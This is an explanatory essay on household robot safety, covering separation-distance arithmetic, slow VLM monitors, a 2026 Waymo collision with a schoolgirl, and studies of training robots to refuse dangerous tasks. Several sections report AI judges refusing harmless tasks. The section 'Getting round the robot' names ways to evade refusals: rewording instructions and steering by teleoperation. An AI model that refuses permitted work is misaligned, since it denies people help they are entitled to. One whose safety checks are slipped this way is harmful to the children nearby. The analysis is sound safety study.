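*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

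The first three terms depend on speed. Let *v*<sub>h</sub> be the person's speed towards the robot, *v*<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed towards the person, *T* the reaction time before braking starts and *B* the braking time. For a robot that brakes steadily,

*S*<sub>h</sub> = *v*<sub>h</sub> × (*T* + *B*), *S*<sub>r</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub> × *T*, *S*<sub>s</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub> × *B* / 2

The person keeps walking the whole time, while the robot's average speed during braking is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* also replaces these terms with speeds and times, and treats the person as a single rigid body to simplify the calculation.

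Suppose an adult approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in ISO's positioning standard, while the robot's arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The table compares a fast sensor with a VLM monitor that takes 3.1 seconds, the average delay that Pu and colleagues measured for theirs. The 0.2 metres for the last three terms is an assumption.

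| Term | Meaning | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 3.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>h</sub> | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 5.44 m |
| *S*<sub>r</sub> | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.05 m | 1.55 m |
| *S*<sub>s</sub> | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub> | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
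| *S*<sub>p</sub> | Total | 0.97 m | 7.27 m |

In the slow case, the person's movement alone takes up 5.4 metres, which is longer than most kitchens. Better brakes would hardly help, because stopping instantly would save only about half a metre.

Even 7.27 metres is too small for a safety calculation, because it is based on an average delay. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional-safety standards call for worst-case software times and an allowance for hardware faults. If the monitor sometimes took twice its average time, the person could walk 10.4 metres before the robot stopped.

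The allowance of 0.2 metres is also on the low side. If the sensor tracks only a person's torso, *C* has to include the length of an outstretched arm, which can add more than half a metre.

### What speed does a kitchen allow?

A kitchen has a fixed size, so it makes more sense to start from the distance available and work out the speed. If *D* is that distance and *M* stands for the last three terms together, the highest permitted speed is

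*v*<sub>r</sub> = (*D* − *M* − *v*<sub>h</sub> × (*T* + *B*)) / (*T* + *B* / 2)

These results again use a braking time of 0.3 seconds, an allowance of 0.2 metres and an assumed toddler walking speed of one metre per second.

| Who approaches, and from where | Reaction time | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1 m away | 0.1 s | 0.64 m/s |
| Adult, 0.9 m away | 0.1 s | 0.24 m/s |
| Adult, 4 m away | 3.1 s | None |
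| Toddler, 4 m away | 3.1 s | 0.12 m/s |
| Toddler, 3 m away | 3.1 s | None |

"None" means the person could reach the robot before it had reacted and stopped, however slowly it was moving. An adult covers almost five metres in the 3.1 seconds before the robot starts to brake.

In the slow cases, the only speed above zero is 12 centimetres per second, and it applies only while the toddler is at the far end of a four-metre room. At that speed, the robot takes more than eight seconds to move a plate one metre.

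A faster model changes the result a good deal. If the robot is moving at 0.25 metres per second, the model has about 1.8 seconds to react when an adult is at the far end of the same kitchen, and 0.7 seconds when the adult is two metres away. Some small models that run on robot computers could react within these times if their judgement were good enough.

A sensible designer would not make the robot wait for a VLM before stopping for a person, because the geometric layer can stop it for anything that comes within about a metre, whether a toddler or a chair on castors. The robot needs the VLM only to avoid stopping for the chair, and the extra six metres in the first table come from making it wait for that decision. The VLM's slow judgement is better used to set the size of the margin before anyone approaches.

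### Margins that depend on meaning

The formula has no term for how badly a contact would hurt. Taken literally, it lets a robot with a fast sensor move at 1.6 metres per second when a toddler is a metre away, compared with 0.64 for an adult, because the toddler walks more slowly. The robot should instead move more slowly near the toddler, who may lunge without warning and whose face is about level with the worktop. The system therefore has to judge who is in the room and set a lower speed for a child, which the fast layer can then apply.

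A robot holding a blade needs a wider margin because the blade extends its reach. If a 20-centimetre blade points outwards, an adult a metre from the gripper is only 80 centimetres from the tip, and under the formula, the robot can't move towards them at all. To keep its original speed, the robot needs a gap of 1.2 metres between the gripper and the person.

Near a blind corner, *D* is the distance at which a sensor could first detect somebody. If a doorway is 80 centimetres from the arm, the arm therefore cannot move towards it at all, even if the next room is empty, because somebody could come through at an adult's walking speed. The robot can work further from the door or keep the arm almost still while near it. The restriction does not apply when the door is closed, provided the robot can detect it opening.

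Chen and Chandra tested a margin of this kind in simulation. Their system uses a VLM with seven billion parameters to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the robot should yield to whatever is in front of it. A higher score makes the robot's safety filter more cautious. They placed either a person or a harmless object in the same position, so the geometric measurements were identical.

The robot left 1.14 metres around the object and 1.55 metres around the person. Three systems without a VLM each left the same gap around both. The robot's path past the object was only 1.4% longer than with geometry alone, whereas a fixed setting that left a similarly wide gap around everything made it 5.0% longer.

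The wider gap helped when the person moved. A robot using only geometry hit people who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, while the robot with the VLM avoided people crossing at up to 0.85 metres per second. When a person standing still in a cluttered warehouse suddenly began to walk, the three systems without a VLM hit the person in every trial, and the system with the VLM never did. But the researchers searched many combinations of timing and speed to find cases like this, so the results show that the margin can prevent a collision but give little indication of how often it would.

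One of the three losing systems started its detour much earlier and gave the person more room, but still hit them. Distance helps only if some remains between the robot and the person when the person moves.

The VLM's score is also coarse. A hospital bed scored 0.553, slightly more than a single person at 0.513, and a cardboard box scored 0.357. The ranking is defensible because the question was about yielding, not danger. In a kitchen, though, a child beside a knife might score no higher than a child beside a spoon. On five matched pairs of images, the much larger GPT-5.6 separated people from objects by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.14 for the small model, but it was too slow to run in the control loop.

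### When the last answer is out of date

A margin based on a VLM's answer becomes less reliable as the answer ages. Chen and Chandra's system discards an answer after 1.8 seconds and goes back to geometry alone. The geometric setting is the least cautious the system allows at any moment, so discarding an old answer never makes the robot more careful. If the VLM stops responding while the robot is passing a toddler, the robot returns to the smaller gap set by geometry.

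They also count an answer's age from when it arrives, not from when the camera took the picture. The difference is small with their average delay of 0.158 seconds. But if a model took 3.1 seconds to answer, an answer at the age limit would be based on a picture of the kitchen taken 4.9 seconds earlier, and a child could have come in from the hall since then.

A more cautious rule widens the gap around an object as the last "not a person" answer gets older, until a new answer arrives. Engineers compared this rule with two simpler ones on a small, low-cost tabletop arm that had to carry things past a box. When the arm always assumed the box might be a person, it stood still while the box was there, so it never finished unless someone took the box away. When it trusted the latest answer completely, it delivered in all six runs but once ended up inside the area where the camera had located the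 obstacle. With the widening gap, it delivered in two of three runs and stayed outside that area in all three.

About nine runs are too few to show which rule is safer, and the one intrusion followed a brief loss of camera tracking that could have happened under any of the rules. In simulations with many more runs, the ageing rule was safer than trusting the latest answer when neither rule added a fixed buffer to the gap, but this advantage disappeared when both added the same buffer. Always treating the intruder as a person was safest of all if the intruder soon left. A fixed worst-case margin is therefore hard to beat for a hand that comes and goes, but it is useless for a cereal box left on the counter.

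The small VLM on that arm answered in under half a second, but the arm also had to finish its current movement command before it could stop. Finishing the command took thousands of times longer than the geometric calculation. The engineers concluded that geometric checks should handle anything moving into the arm's path, and that the VLM should adjust the margin for lasting conditions. The kitchen calculations support this, since even a good answer in half a second would take up more than half the time of a child's typical reach.

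### A school street in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

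According to Waymo, the fast part of the system worked. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The regulators' published accounts don't contradict these speeds, and the NTSB also gives 17 miles per hour as the speed before braking.

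A car at 17 miles per hour covers 7.6 metres a second. If it had waited 3.1 seconds for a VLM to classify the shape as a child or something else, it would have travelled almost 24 metres before braking, so braking at once for anything that steps into the road was clearly right.

Waymo's comparison gives the imaginary human driver the same starting speed as the car, so it can't show whether 17 miles per hour was sensible. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A slow model could have recognised these precursors well before the girl appeared.

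The car was under the 25-mile-per-hour limit of the school zone it was in, but the collision happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour school zone. A rough calculation suggests that a car doing 15 miles per hour would have stopped just short of the point of impact with the same braking over the same distance. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car doing up to √253, or about 15.9, miles per hour.

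This calculation depends on Waymo's own figure for the impact speed. It doesn't account for the girl's movement, and a slower car would have met her at a different point in her crossing, or not at all. It also leaves out the shorter distance a slower car travels before its brakes take hold, which would help.

At 10 miles per hour instead of 17, the car would have taken about nine seconds longer to cover 100 metres. That delay seems worthwhile when children are around and a row of tall vehicles hides the kerb, even though most cars that slow down on such a street will meet nobody.

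The investigators have not said whether they agree. The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no probable cause, and NHTSA's document only opens an inquiry. The accounts also differ on details. NHTSA describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, based on video, describes cars queueing at a stop sign.

Public reaction was similarly divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that critics wanted the service suspended while some local advocates defended the company. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) discussed the collision as part of the wider argument over whether driverless cars are safer than people. It was the second recorded contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Without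 a count of miles driven near schools, two cases are weak evidence of how often such contacts happen. A narrower question is whether the car was going too fast for that street, which is possible even if it braked better than a human would have.

In a kitchen, an open fridge door or an island can hide a toddler until she is within a metre of the arm, much as a parked SUV can hide a pedestrian from a driver. A robot that slows down near such obstructions, before it has detected anyone, gives its fast layer more time to react.

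### Dangers that distance from the robot can't prevent

In Santa Monica, the moving car was the danger, so a lower speed would have reduced it directly. But when a child takes a knife from the counter, the knife is just as dangerous however slow or distant the robot is. Likewise, a pan of oil ignites just as readily with the robot three metres away, and a cat can land on a hot ring in an empty kitchen.

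A margin can even delay help. Suppose a robot keeps two metres from any toddler and moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second while she is in the room. If she heads for a knife, the robot needs eight seconds to cross those two metres. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether it may break the margin to help. Because current models often raise false alarms, a spoken warning from where it stands is usually the better choice.

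Moving slowly also makes a danger last longer. A robot carrying a knife two metres to a drawer takes four seconds at 50 centimetres per second, but about 17 seconds at 12 centimetres per second. If nobody is near and the path is clear, putting the knife away briskly may be safer than carrying it slowly, because a child has less time to arrive.

Low force has a different limitation, because the pressure it produces depends on the contact area. If an arm presses with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two bags of sugar, over 10 square centimetres of padding, the pressure is 2 newtons per square centimetre. On a knife tip with an area of 0.1 square millimetres, the same force produces 20,000 newtons per square centimetre. A force limit that makes an empty gripper safe to bump into therefore does not ensure safety when the gripper holds a blade.

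### Changing the tools instead

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard before they guard against it. The general machinery standard, ISO 12100, puts safe design first, protective devices second and warnings last. In the kitchen, this means considering whether the knife, the pan and the arm can be made safer before working out how quickly a robot could respond.

If the robot unsheathes a knife only to cut and sheathes it again before letting go, a knife on the counter is nearly as harmless as a spoon, and the geometric layer no longer has to tell the two apart. A blade inside a closed food processor that won't run with the lid open is also nearly harmless, as are unused knives in a locked drawer.

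These measures also have gaps. The blade is bare during cutting, when a child's hand might appear beside it. A toddler may learn to pull the sheath off. And the robot can't sheathe a knife that a parent has put down unless it notices the knife, though it may have several minutes to do so.

Lids help most when the robot is carrying hot liquid. It has to stop slowly with an open cup to avoid spilling, but with a tight lid it can brake hard. A lid on a pan of heating oil also helps, but it hides the haze that a camera could otherwise detect as a warning sign. A hob that cuts the heat automatically works better for the pan.

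A light, padded arm reduces the harm from the robot's own body. The energy in a moving arm is ½*mv*², so halving its moving mass halves the energy, and halving its speed cuts it to a quarter. The lower mass helps even when the VLM has missed the child. But a light arm can't lift a full casserole dish, and padding makes the gripper clumsier with small things.

These changes don't depend on a timely judgement, so they are the best protection against the hazards that leave the least time to respond.

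### What caution costs

Suppose a robot has kitchen work that takes an hour at normal speed, and it slows to a quarter of that speed whenever a child is present. If a child is there for a tenth of the work, the job takes 78 minutes instead of 60. If the robot always moved at the slower speed, the job would take four hours, and most families would stop using the robot or turn the limit off.

The 78-minute figure holds only if the robot always knows whether a child is there. If it slows down only after detecting a child, it will move at full speed near any child it misses. It is safer to move slowly by default and speed up only while the VLM has recently confirmed that no child is around. If the VLM confirms this for 80% of the child-free work, the hour of work takes about 110 minutes. This is a substantial delay, but the robot's mistakes then mostly waste time rather than endanger a child.

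The triggers for caution must also be rare enough that the robot can sometimes run at normal speed. The instructions for Pu and colleagues' small model contrast a robot in completely free space with one that is within 50 centimetres of any object, person or piece of furniture, is holding something, or is near a stove or sink. These conditions are reasonable grounds for consulting a larger model, but a kitchen robot that slowed down for them would be slow almost all the time.

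Stopping a robot causes problems beyond the lost time. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* models industrial robots that pause whenever the estimated chance of a collision exceeds a threshold. The length of each pause depends on where people move, so a scheduler can't predict the delay when it assigns the task. In a factory, these delays disrupt the plan for the shift. In a kitchen, a pan of onions keeps frying while the robot waits for somebody to move, so a pause meant to prevent one accident can cause another. The robot should therefore turn down the heat before a long wait, or the hob should do so automatically.

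A robot's slowness also affects what people do. If the robot takes half an hour to drain a pan of pasta, a tired parent will do it instead, perhaps with a toddler at their feet. The parent can recognise the danger of the boiling water but is busy and distracted. Whether this is safer than a slow robot depends on the parent and the robot, and a designer can't tell by counting only accidents that involve the robot.

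Selective caution and safer tools keep most of the robot's usefulness, with modest drawbacks. They are not enough for jobs such as deep-frying or carving beside a small child, where the hot oil or bare blade is part of the work and the only speed that satisfies the formula is close to zero. In those cases, the robot can only wait until the child has left or not start the job.

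## When should the robot decline the task?

A robot should decline a task that brings a danger it could not foresee, respond to in time or keep at a safe distance. Deep-frying with a toddler in the kitchen is a clear case. The child can reach for the pan handle in about a second, but a VLM may need three seconds to recognise the danger, and the hot oil has to stay on the hob throughout.

A slow model is fast enough to decide whether to decline a task. Nobody is in danger while the robot takes ten seconds to decide whether to start frying, so it has time to look round the room, reason at length and ask a question.

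Declining a task prevents only the hazards that the robot's own work would create. If a parent has left a knife on the counter, the robot has no task to decline unless the parent has asked it to watch their child. It should also decline that request, because it is too slow to be the only one watching the child.

### Four forms of refusal

| Form | Example | What the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
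| The maker excludes a kind of task for good | The robot never handles hot oil | What it is about to handle |
| The robot declines under present conditions | No frying while a toddler is in the room | Who is in the room |
| The robot postpones the task or asks for an adult | It fries after bedtime, or once a parent has taken the child next door | Who is in the room and who might come in |
| The robot does the safe part and hands over the rest | It washes the potatoes and lays the table, and a parent does the frying | Where the dangerous part begins |

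Permanently excluding frying is the most dependable option, because it works even when the robot fails to notice the child. But it also rules out frying when the child is away for the weekend. A robot that decides based on current conditions can still fry at such times, but it will also start frying if it overlooks a toddler behind the kitchen island. It is therefore safer for the robot to fry only when it has evidence that no child is there than to fry whenever it hasn't detected one.

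Postponing works for tasks without a deadline. A robot has to hand a task over to a person before the danger starts, because if it heats oil and then calls a parent, it may leave a hot pan unattended.

### What makers exclude

1X, which sells a humanoid home robot called NEO, seems to rule out the most obvious dangers. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. That would exclude the chef's knife and the pan of oil. It is unclear whether NEO is unable to hold a knife or 1X has chosen not to let it.

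1X's product page, *NEO*, lists weight limits of 18 pounds (8 kilograms) for an arm and 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for carrying. The company's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict the robot to personal, domestic use and don't exclude any particular chore, but buyers must later accept separate terms of sale.

Excluding sharp objects makes sense even for a robot as soft as NEO. 1X wraps the body in a cushioning lattice and reports a low score on a measure of head injury from blows, but the cushioning doesn't protect people from a blade in the robot's hand, and the score doesn't measure cuts. 1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, 16 times the speed assumed earlier for a slow arm.

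NEO also has a form of handover, in which owners schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it doesn't know. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (Dolejš, 2026) reported in November that NEO still managed only basic household jobs by itself and relied on this guidance for the rest. A remote operator can probably tell a knife from a spoon at a glance, but is still slow to respond. If the connection adds 0.2 seconds and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react (both assumptions), a child's typical reach is over before the robot's arm begins to move. Handing a dangerous job to a remote operator therefore doesn't make it safe to do beside a toddler.

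Makers of simpler robots exclude similar things. The *Safety Warning* for temi, a wheeled home robot with a tray, tells owners not to put hot drinks, open containers of liquid, or flammable or fragile objects on the tray. Children under 13 may use the robot only with constant adult supervision, and owners must not leave pets alone with it.

Robot vacuums come with narrower rules. SwitchBot's *Safety Information* prohibits using the vacuum to pick up sharp objects, and a manual on Manuals.online also prohibits picking up burning substances. Philips (2021) lets children aged eight and over use its vacuum with supervision or instruction. It tells owners to keep the vacuum out of reach of younger children, which is hard because it drives around on the floor.

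The manual on Manuals.online also tells owners to keep children and pets a safe distance from the running vacuum. A family can do that by running the vacuum while everyone is out, but can't do the same with a robot that cooks dinner. The owner also has to enforce these exclusions. A warning in a manual doesn't stop a guest from putting a mug of hot tea on temi's tray, but a robot that recognised the mug could refuse to drive off with it.

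### What the rules expect of makers

Makers can't meet their legal duties just by using the manual to rule out difficult cases. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Like ISO 12100, it ranks warnings to users last among the ways to reduce risk. A toddler in a family kitchen is foreseeable, so a sentence telling parents to keep her out would be a weak defence if the maker could have built the robot to check for her.

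The regulation also requires makers to assess the foreseeable hazards of behaviour that a machine develops after sale. For example, a robot that does only safe chores at delivery may later learn a hazardous one, such as frying.

ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots takes a similar approach to the home. Under the standard, designers should consider people with different levels of knowledge and physical ability, wrong decisions by the robot, and people or animals that move unexpectedly. But neither the standard nor the regulation specifies whether a robot may fry food beside a child, so makers have to decide that in their own risk assessments.

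In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) says the standards for humanoids that work among people are far from ready. He also reports that Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, thinks a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance made a mistake much earlier. Cass's claim is too strong when a child runs in without warning, but it fits a robot that agreed to fry while a child was standing there.

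### Learning a task without learning when to refuse

A rule against a task protects people only if the robot's controller follows it. Chen and colleagues used HazardArena's matched pairs of safe and dangerous scenes to test whether VLA policies refuse dangerous tasks without special training. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop; in another, it hands a baby a toy or a knife.

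The full collection has 51 dangerous tasks in seven categories, including fire, electricity, chemicals and injury to people. For the main experiment, the researchers chose ten pairs, each with a safe and a dangerous version of a task, and trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. At the end of training, the policy π0 completed an average of 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation.

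Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification". The training made π0 more skilful without giving it a preference for dangerous tasks, and π0 applied that skill to any task it was instructed to do. A less skilful policy would have had a better safety record only because it failed more often.

A robot can fail at a dangerous task without declining it, for example by dropping a knife on the way to handing it to a baby. The researchers therefore also recorded how often the arm reached a position where harm was imminent. π0 reached such a position in 61% of the dangerous runs, nearly twice as often as it completed the task. When the task was to hand a dangerous object to a baby, it reached that position in 94% of runs and completed the task in 67%.

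### Training a robot to refuse

The researchers then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, which their software generated. In each one, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to move towards the objects, and returns to its resting position before it can do any harm.

| π0, average across tasks | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, safe training only | 36% | 33% |
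| Simulation, with refusals | 36% | 4% |
| Real arm, safe training only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Real arm, with refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% rate on the real arm comes from two completed tasks in 500 trials. In the baby task, which used a soft mannequin, dangerous completions fell from 82 in 100 to none, while safe ones fell only from 89 to 83. With just 100 trials, the true rate of dangerous completions could still be as high as about 3%.

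In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that look and sound alike, including the baby task. The policies were much better at refusing to push something into a socket or put something on a stove. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal training can teach a policy to recognise surface patterns instead of the danger itself. The test on a real robot arm could not rule this out, because it used only one dangerous instruction for each kind of task and moved the objects by no more than about five centimetres.

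In HazardArena's tests, the instruction itself is dangerous from the start. A robot told to hand a knife to a baby can recognise the danger from the words alone and refuse. But if a robot is told to clear the counter, the instruction is harmless, and the danger begins when a child walks in. HazardArena therefore gives good evidence that designers can train robots to refuse dangerous instructions, but little evidence about training them to refuse ordinary instructions when the scene makes them dangerous.

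### A second model as judge

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the policy unchanged and having a VLM approve its actions. The VLM received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. It approved or rejected the action at the start of the task and again about every 20 control steps. If it rejected the action, the arm held still.

With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the check caught 77% of dangerous tasks on average across the seven categories and blocked 10% of harmless ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but also blocked a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. It caught 93% of dangers to people. It missed every case of damage to property, such as throwing away valuables, apparently because it did not classify this as harm.

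The researchers also varied what the judge received:

| Input to Qwen3-VL-32B | Dangerous tasks caught | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and image | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Instruction only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

The judge relied mostly on the wording of the instruction. This is a weakness in a kitchen, where a toddler's arrival changes the image but not the instruction. The judge did block fewer harmless tasks when it could see the scene, 13.8% instead of 25%.

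Verdicts took 3.04 seconds on average, which is fast enough only before the task starts. The hold command can also open the gripper, which would be a mistake if the robot were holding a knife.

### Reject the task or change the path?

A robot can do many dangerous tasks safely by taking a different path. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, the November 2026 paper discussed earlier, describes a system that first checks whether any path would make the task safe. If none would, the system rejects the task; otherwise, it sets limits on the robot's motion.

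The VLM outputs its decision by selecting from a fixed set of software functions. One function rejects the task, and the others limit the robot's motion, for example by preventing it from going above, below or inside a particular object.

The researchers tested three tasks that the robot should reject: putting a metal cup in a microwave, putting a fork in a toaster, and pouring soap into a mug someone wants to drink from. Three other tasks only required care, such as carrying raw steak to a chopping board without dripping on things. Three more were harmless versions of those, such as moving a cube instead of a cup of coffee next to a laptop. The researchers repeated the tasks with the objects in different positions and compared several versions of the system, all using GPT-4o.

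| Input to the model | Dangerous tasks rejected | Other tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 96 of 96 | 105 of 183 |
| Instruction and written description of the scene | 96 of 96 | 141 of 183 |
| Instruction and image | 96 of 96 | 127 of 183 |
| Instruction, written description and menu | 96 of 96 | 54 of 183 |
| Instruction, image and menu | 96 of 96 | 0 of 183 |

Every version rejected all the dangerous tasks, so those tasks were too easy to show differences between the versions. The versions differed in how many other tasks they rejected. The menu probably helped by giving the model a milder response to a possible hazard than rejecting the task, and the image by letting it check whether the hazard was present.

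The perfect score covers nine kinds of task, so it is weaker evidence than 279 separate decisions would be. The menu also seems to matter less for newer models. In a preliminary comparison, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 79.8% of tasks without it, while GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected none with or without it.

No scene in the study included a person or an animal. The system uses only an image taken at the start, so it also can't withdraw its approval if a toddler comes in later. A kitchen robot would need to reassess whether to proceed before each dangerous step, and also check whether it could make the step safe in time if a child came in partway through.

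### Comparing the harms

Refusing isn't automatically safe, because somebody else may then do the job. A sensible rule compares what happens if the robot acts, if it refuses and a person takes over, and if it has to stop halfway:

harm if the robot acts = (1 − *s*) × *F* + *s* × *M*

harm if it refuses = *w* × *P*

*F* is the expected harm when the robot finishes the job, *s* is the chance that it has to stop halfway, and *M* is the expected harm when it stops halfway. *w* is the chance that a person does the job instead, and *P* is the expected harm when they do. For simplicity, the second line assumes no harm if nobody does the job.

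These invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose a robot that fries with a toddler in the room causes 40 injuries per 100,000 meals it finishes. It has to stop halfway through one meal in ten, and half-finished meals, which leave hot oil on the hob, lead to 100 injuries per 100,000. If the robot accepts the task, the expected rate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 injuries per 100,000 meals.

If the robot refuses, 60% of parents fry the food themselves with the toddler still there, and the rest make something cold. An attentive parent causes 30 injuries per 100,000 meals, and a tired parent causes 90. The robot can instead offer to fry the food after the child's bedtime, when it causes 3 injuries per 100,000 meals. Suppose 70% of families accept this offer, and in the other 30% a parent fries the food immediately.

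| Robot's choice | Injuries per 100,000 meals, attentive parent | Injuries per 100,000 meals, tired parent |
|---|---|---|
| Fry now | 46 | 46 |
| Refuse | 18 | 54 |
| Offer to fry after bedtime | 11 | 29 |

A flat refusal to fry more than halves injuries if the parent is attentive, but increases them if the parent is tired. Offering to fry later leads to fewer injuries than either alternative in both cases, because fewer parents end up frying beside the child.

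Swapping jobs could be even better. The parent takes the toddler to another room while the robot does the frying, so the parent handles the part that needs quick judgement about a child. This works only if the parent keeps the toddler out of the kitchen until the oil has cooled.

The rule should also account for the value of the robot's help. Suppose that for every 100,000 times the robot is asked to carry plates past a toddler, 0.5 injuries occur if it agrees and 0.24 if it refuses. A robot that always minimised injuries would never carry the plates. Most families would accept the extra 0.26 injuries in exchange for the help, just as they accept small risks when they cook or use the stairs. The robot should therefore decline only when acting adds more than an agreed amount of harm. People should set that amount, and the maker should disclose it.

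Since a robot couldn't estimate these quantities afresh before every meal, its maker could estimate them for each kind of task from tests and injury records, and give the robot a table of tasks and conditions to look up. *P* is the hardest number to find. Children's Health, a Texas hospital group, cites the World Health Organization's burn registry as showing that about a third of children's burns come from cooking. Cooking by people is therefore far from harmless, but the figure is a share of burns, not a rate per meal, so a designer can't put it straight into the formula.

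### Too many refusals

If dangerous requests are rare, most of the tasks that even a fairly accurate check refuses will be harmless. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A check with the average error rates in HazardArena would stop about 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and the family would soon learn to ignore the robot's reasons for refusing.

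Newer models can still be overcautious. GPT-6 did not wrongly reject any tasks in the risk-field study, but GPT-6 Astra was often overcautious in the EmbodiSafety tests described earlier. This difference is partly because EmbodiSafety also counted unnecessary questions as errors.

In a kitchen, an unnecessary question is a much smaller error than an unnecessary refusal. Asking whether the toddler is staying in the living room takes a few seconds of the parent's time and may give the robot the one fact it lacks. An unsure robot should therefore ask before it refuses, but only when the answer could change its decision, because people will switch off a robot that asks about every plate.

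### Getting round the robot

Families may try to evade a refusal. They could reword the request. HazardArena's judge relied heavily on the instruction, so "put this over there" might get past a check that would have stopped "put the phone on the stove". They could also tell the robot that the child is out. 1X lets owners steer its NEO robot through an app and a virtual-reality headset, which could bypass a refusal that exists only in the AI controller.

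Makers can close some of these routes. A ban on holding hot pans should apply no matter who is steering the robot, so it belongs in the safety filter. The robot should also base its decision on what it sees in the gripper and the room, not only on the wording of the instruction.

It makes sense to let an adult overrule some refusals. A parent may know that the small figure in the doorway is a doll, or that the toddler is behind a locked gate. If the robot refused because of present conditions like these, the parent could confirm the facts and let it continue. A permanent exclusion should have no override, because a tired parent in a hurry would use it.

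Families have less reason to work around a refusal if the robot offers an alternative. It could bake the chips in the oven, which keeps the heat behind a door, or do all the preparation so that the parent only has to fry for five minutes instead of cooking for forty.

### Leaving the risk to a tired parent

The table of invented numbers shows that this objection can be right. Even a careful parent has little time to react. Children's Health advises teaching young children to stay three feet (0.9 metres) from the stove, and a toddler walking at one metre per second crosses that distance in about a second.

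But the robot shouldn't take over the frying just because the parent looks tired. The difference between 54 and 46 is much smaller than the likely error in either number, and the robot can't reliably tell how tired somebody is. It should instead make the parent's job easier in safe ways, such as clearing the floor around the stove, fetching ingredients and moving unused knives out of reach.

### A child who arrives after the task has begun

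A robot may correctly judge that the kitchen is empty, start frying, and have a toddler beside it ten minutes later. Refusing the task then would not remove the hazard, because the oil is already hot. The robot can only choose the least harmful way to stop or finish.

When deciding whether to start, the robot should therefore consider the whole time that the danger will last, because an empty room at the start is weak evidence that the job will be safe. Suppose a toddler wanders into the kitchen at random, once an hour on average. The chance that she comes in during 20 minutes of frying is 28%. If the oil then needs 40 minutes to cool, the chance over the full hour is 63%.

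A closed gate that the robot can detect would be better evidence, as would a parent's agreement to keep the child elsewhere for the next hour. Without either, the robot should decline to heat the oil.

Other jobs are easier to divide into short steps. A robot slicing vegetables can check the room before each vegetable and put the knife away within seconds, so it needs the kitchen to stay empty for only those few seconds. It can accept the job with a toddler in the next room, provided it stops slicing while she is still at the door.
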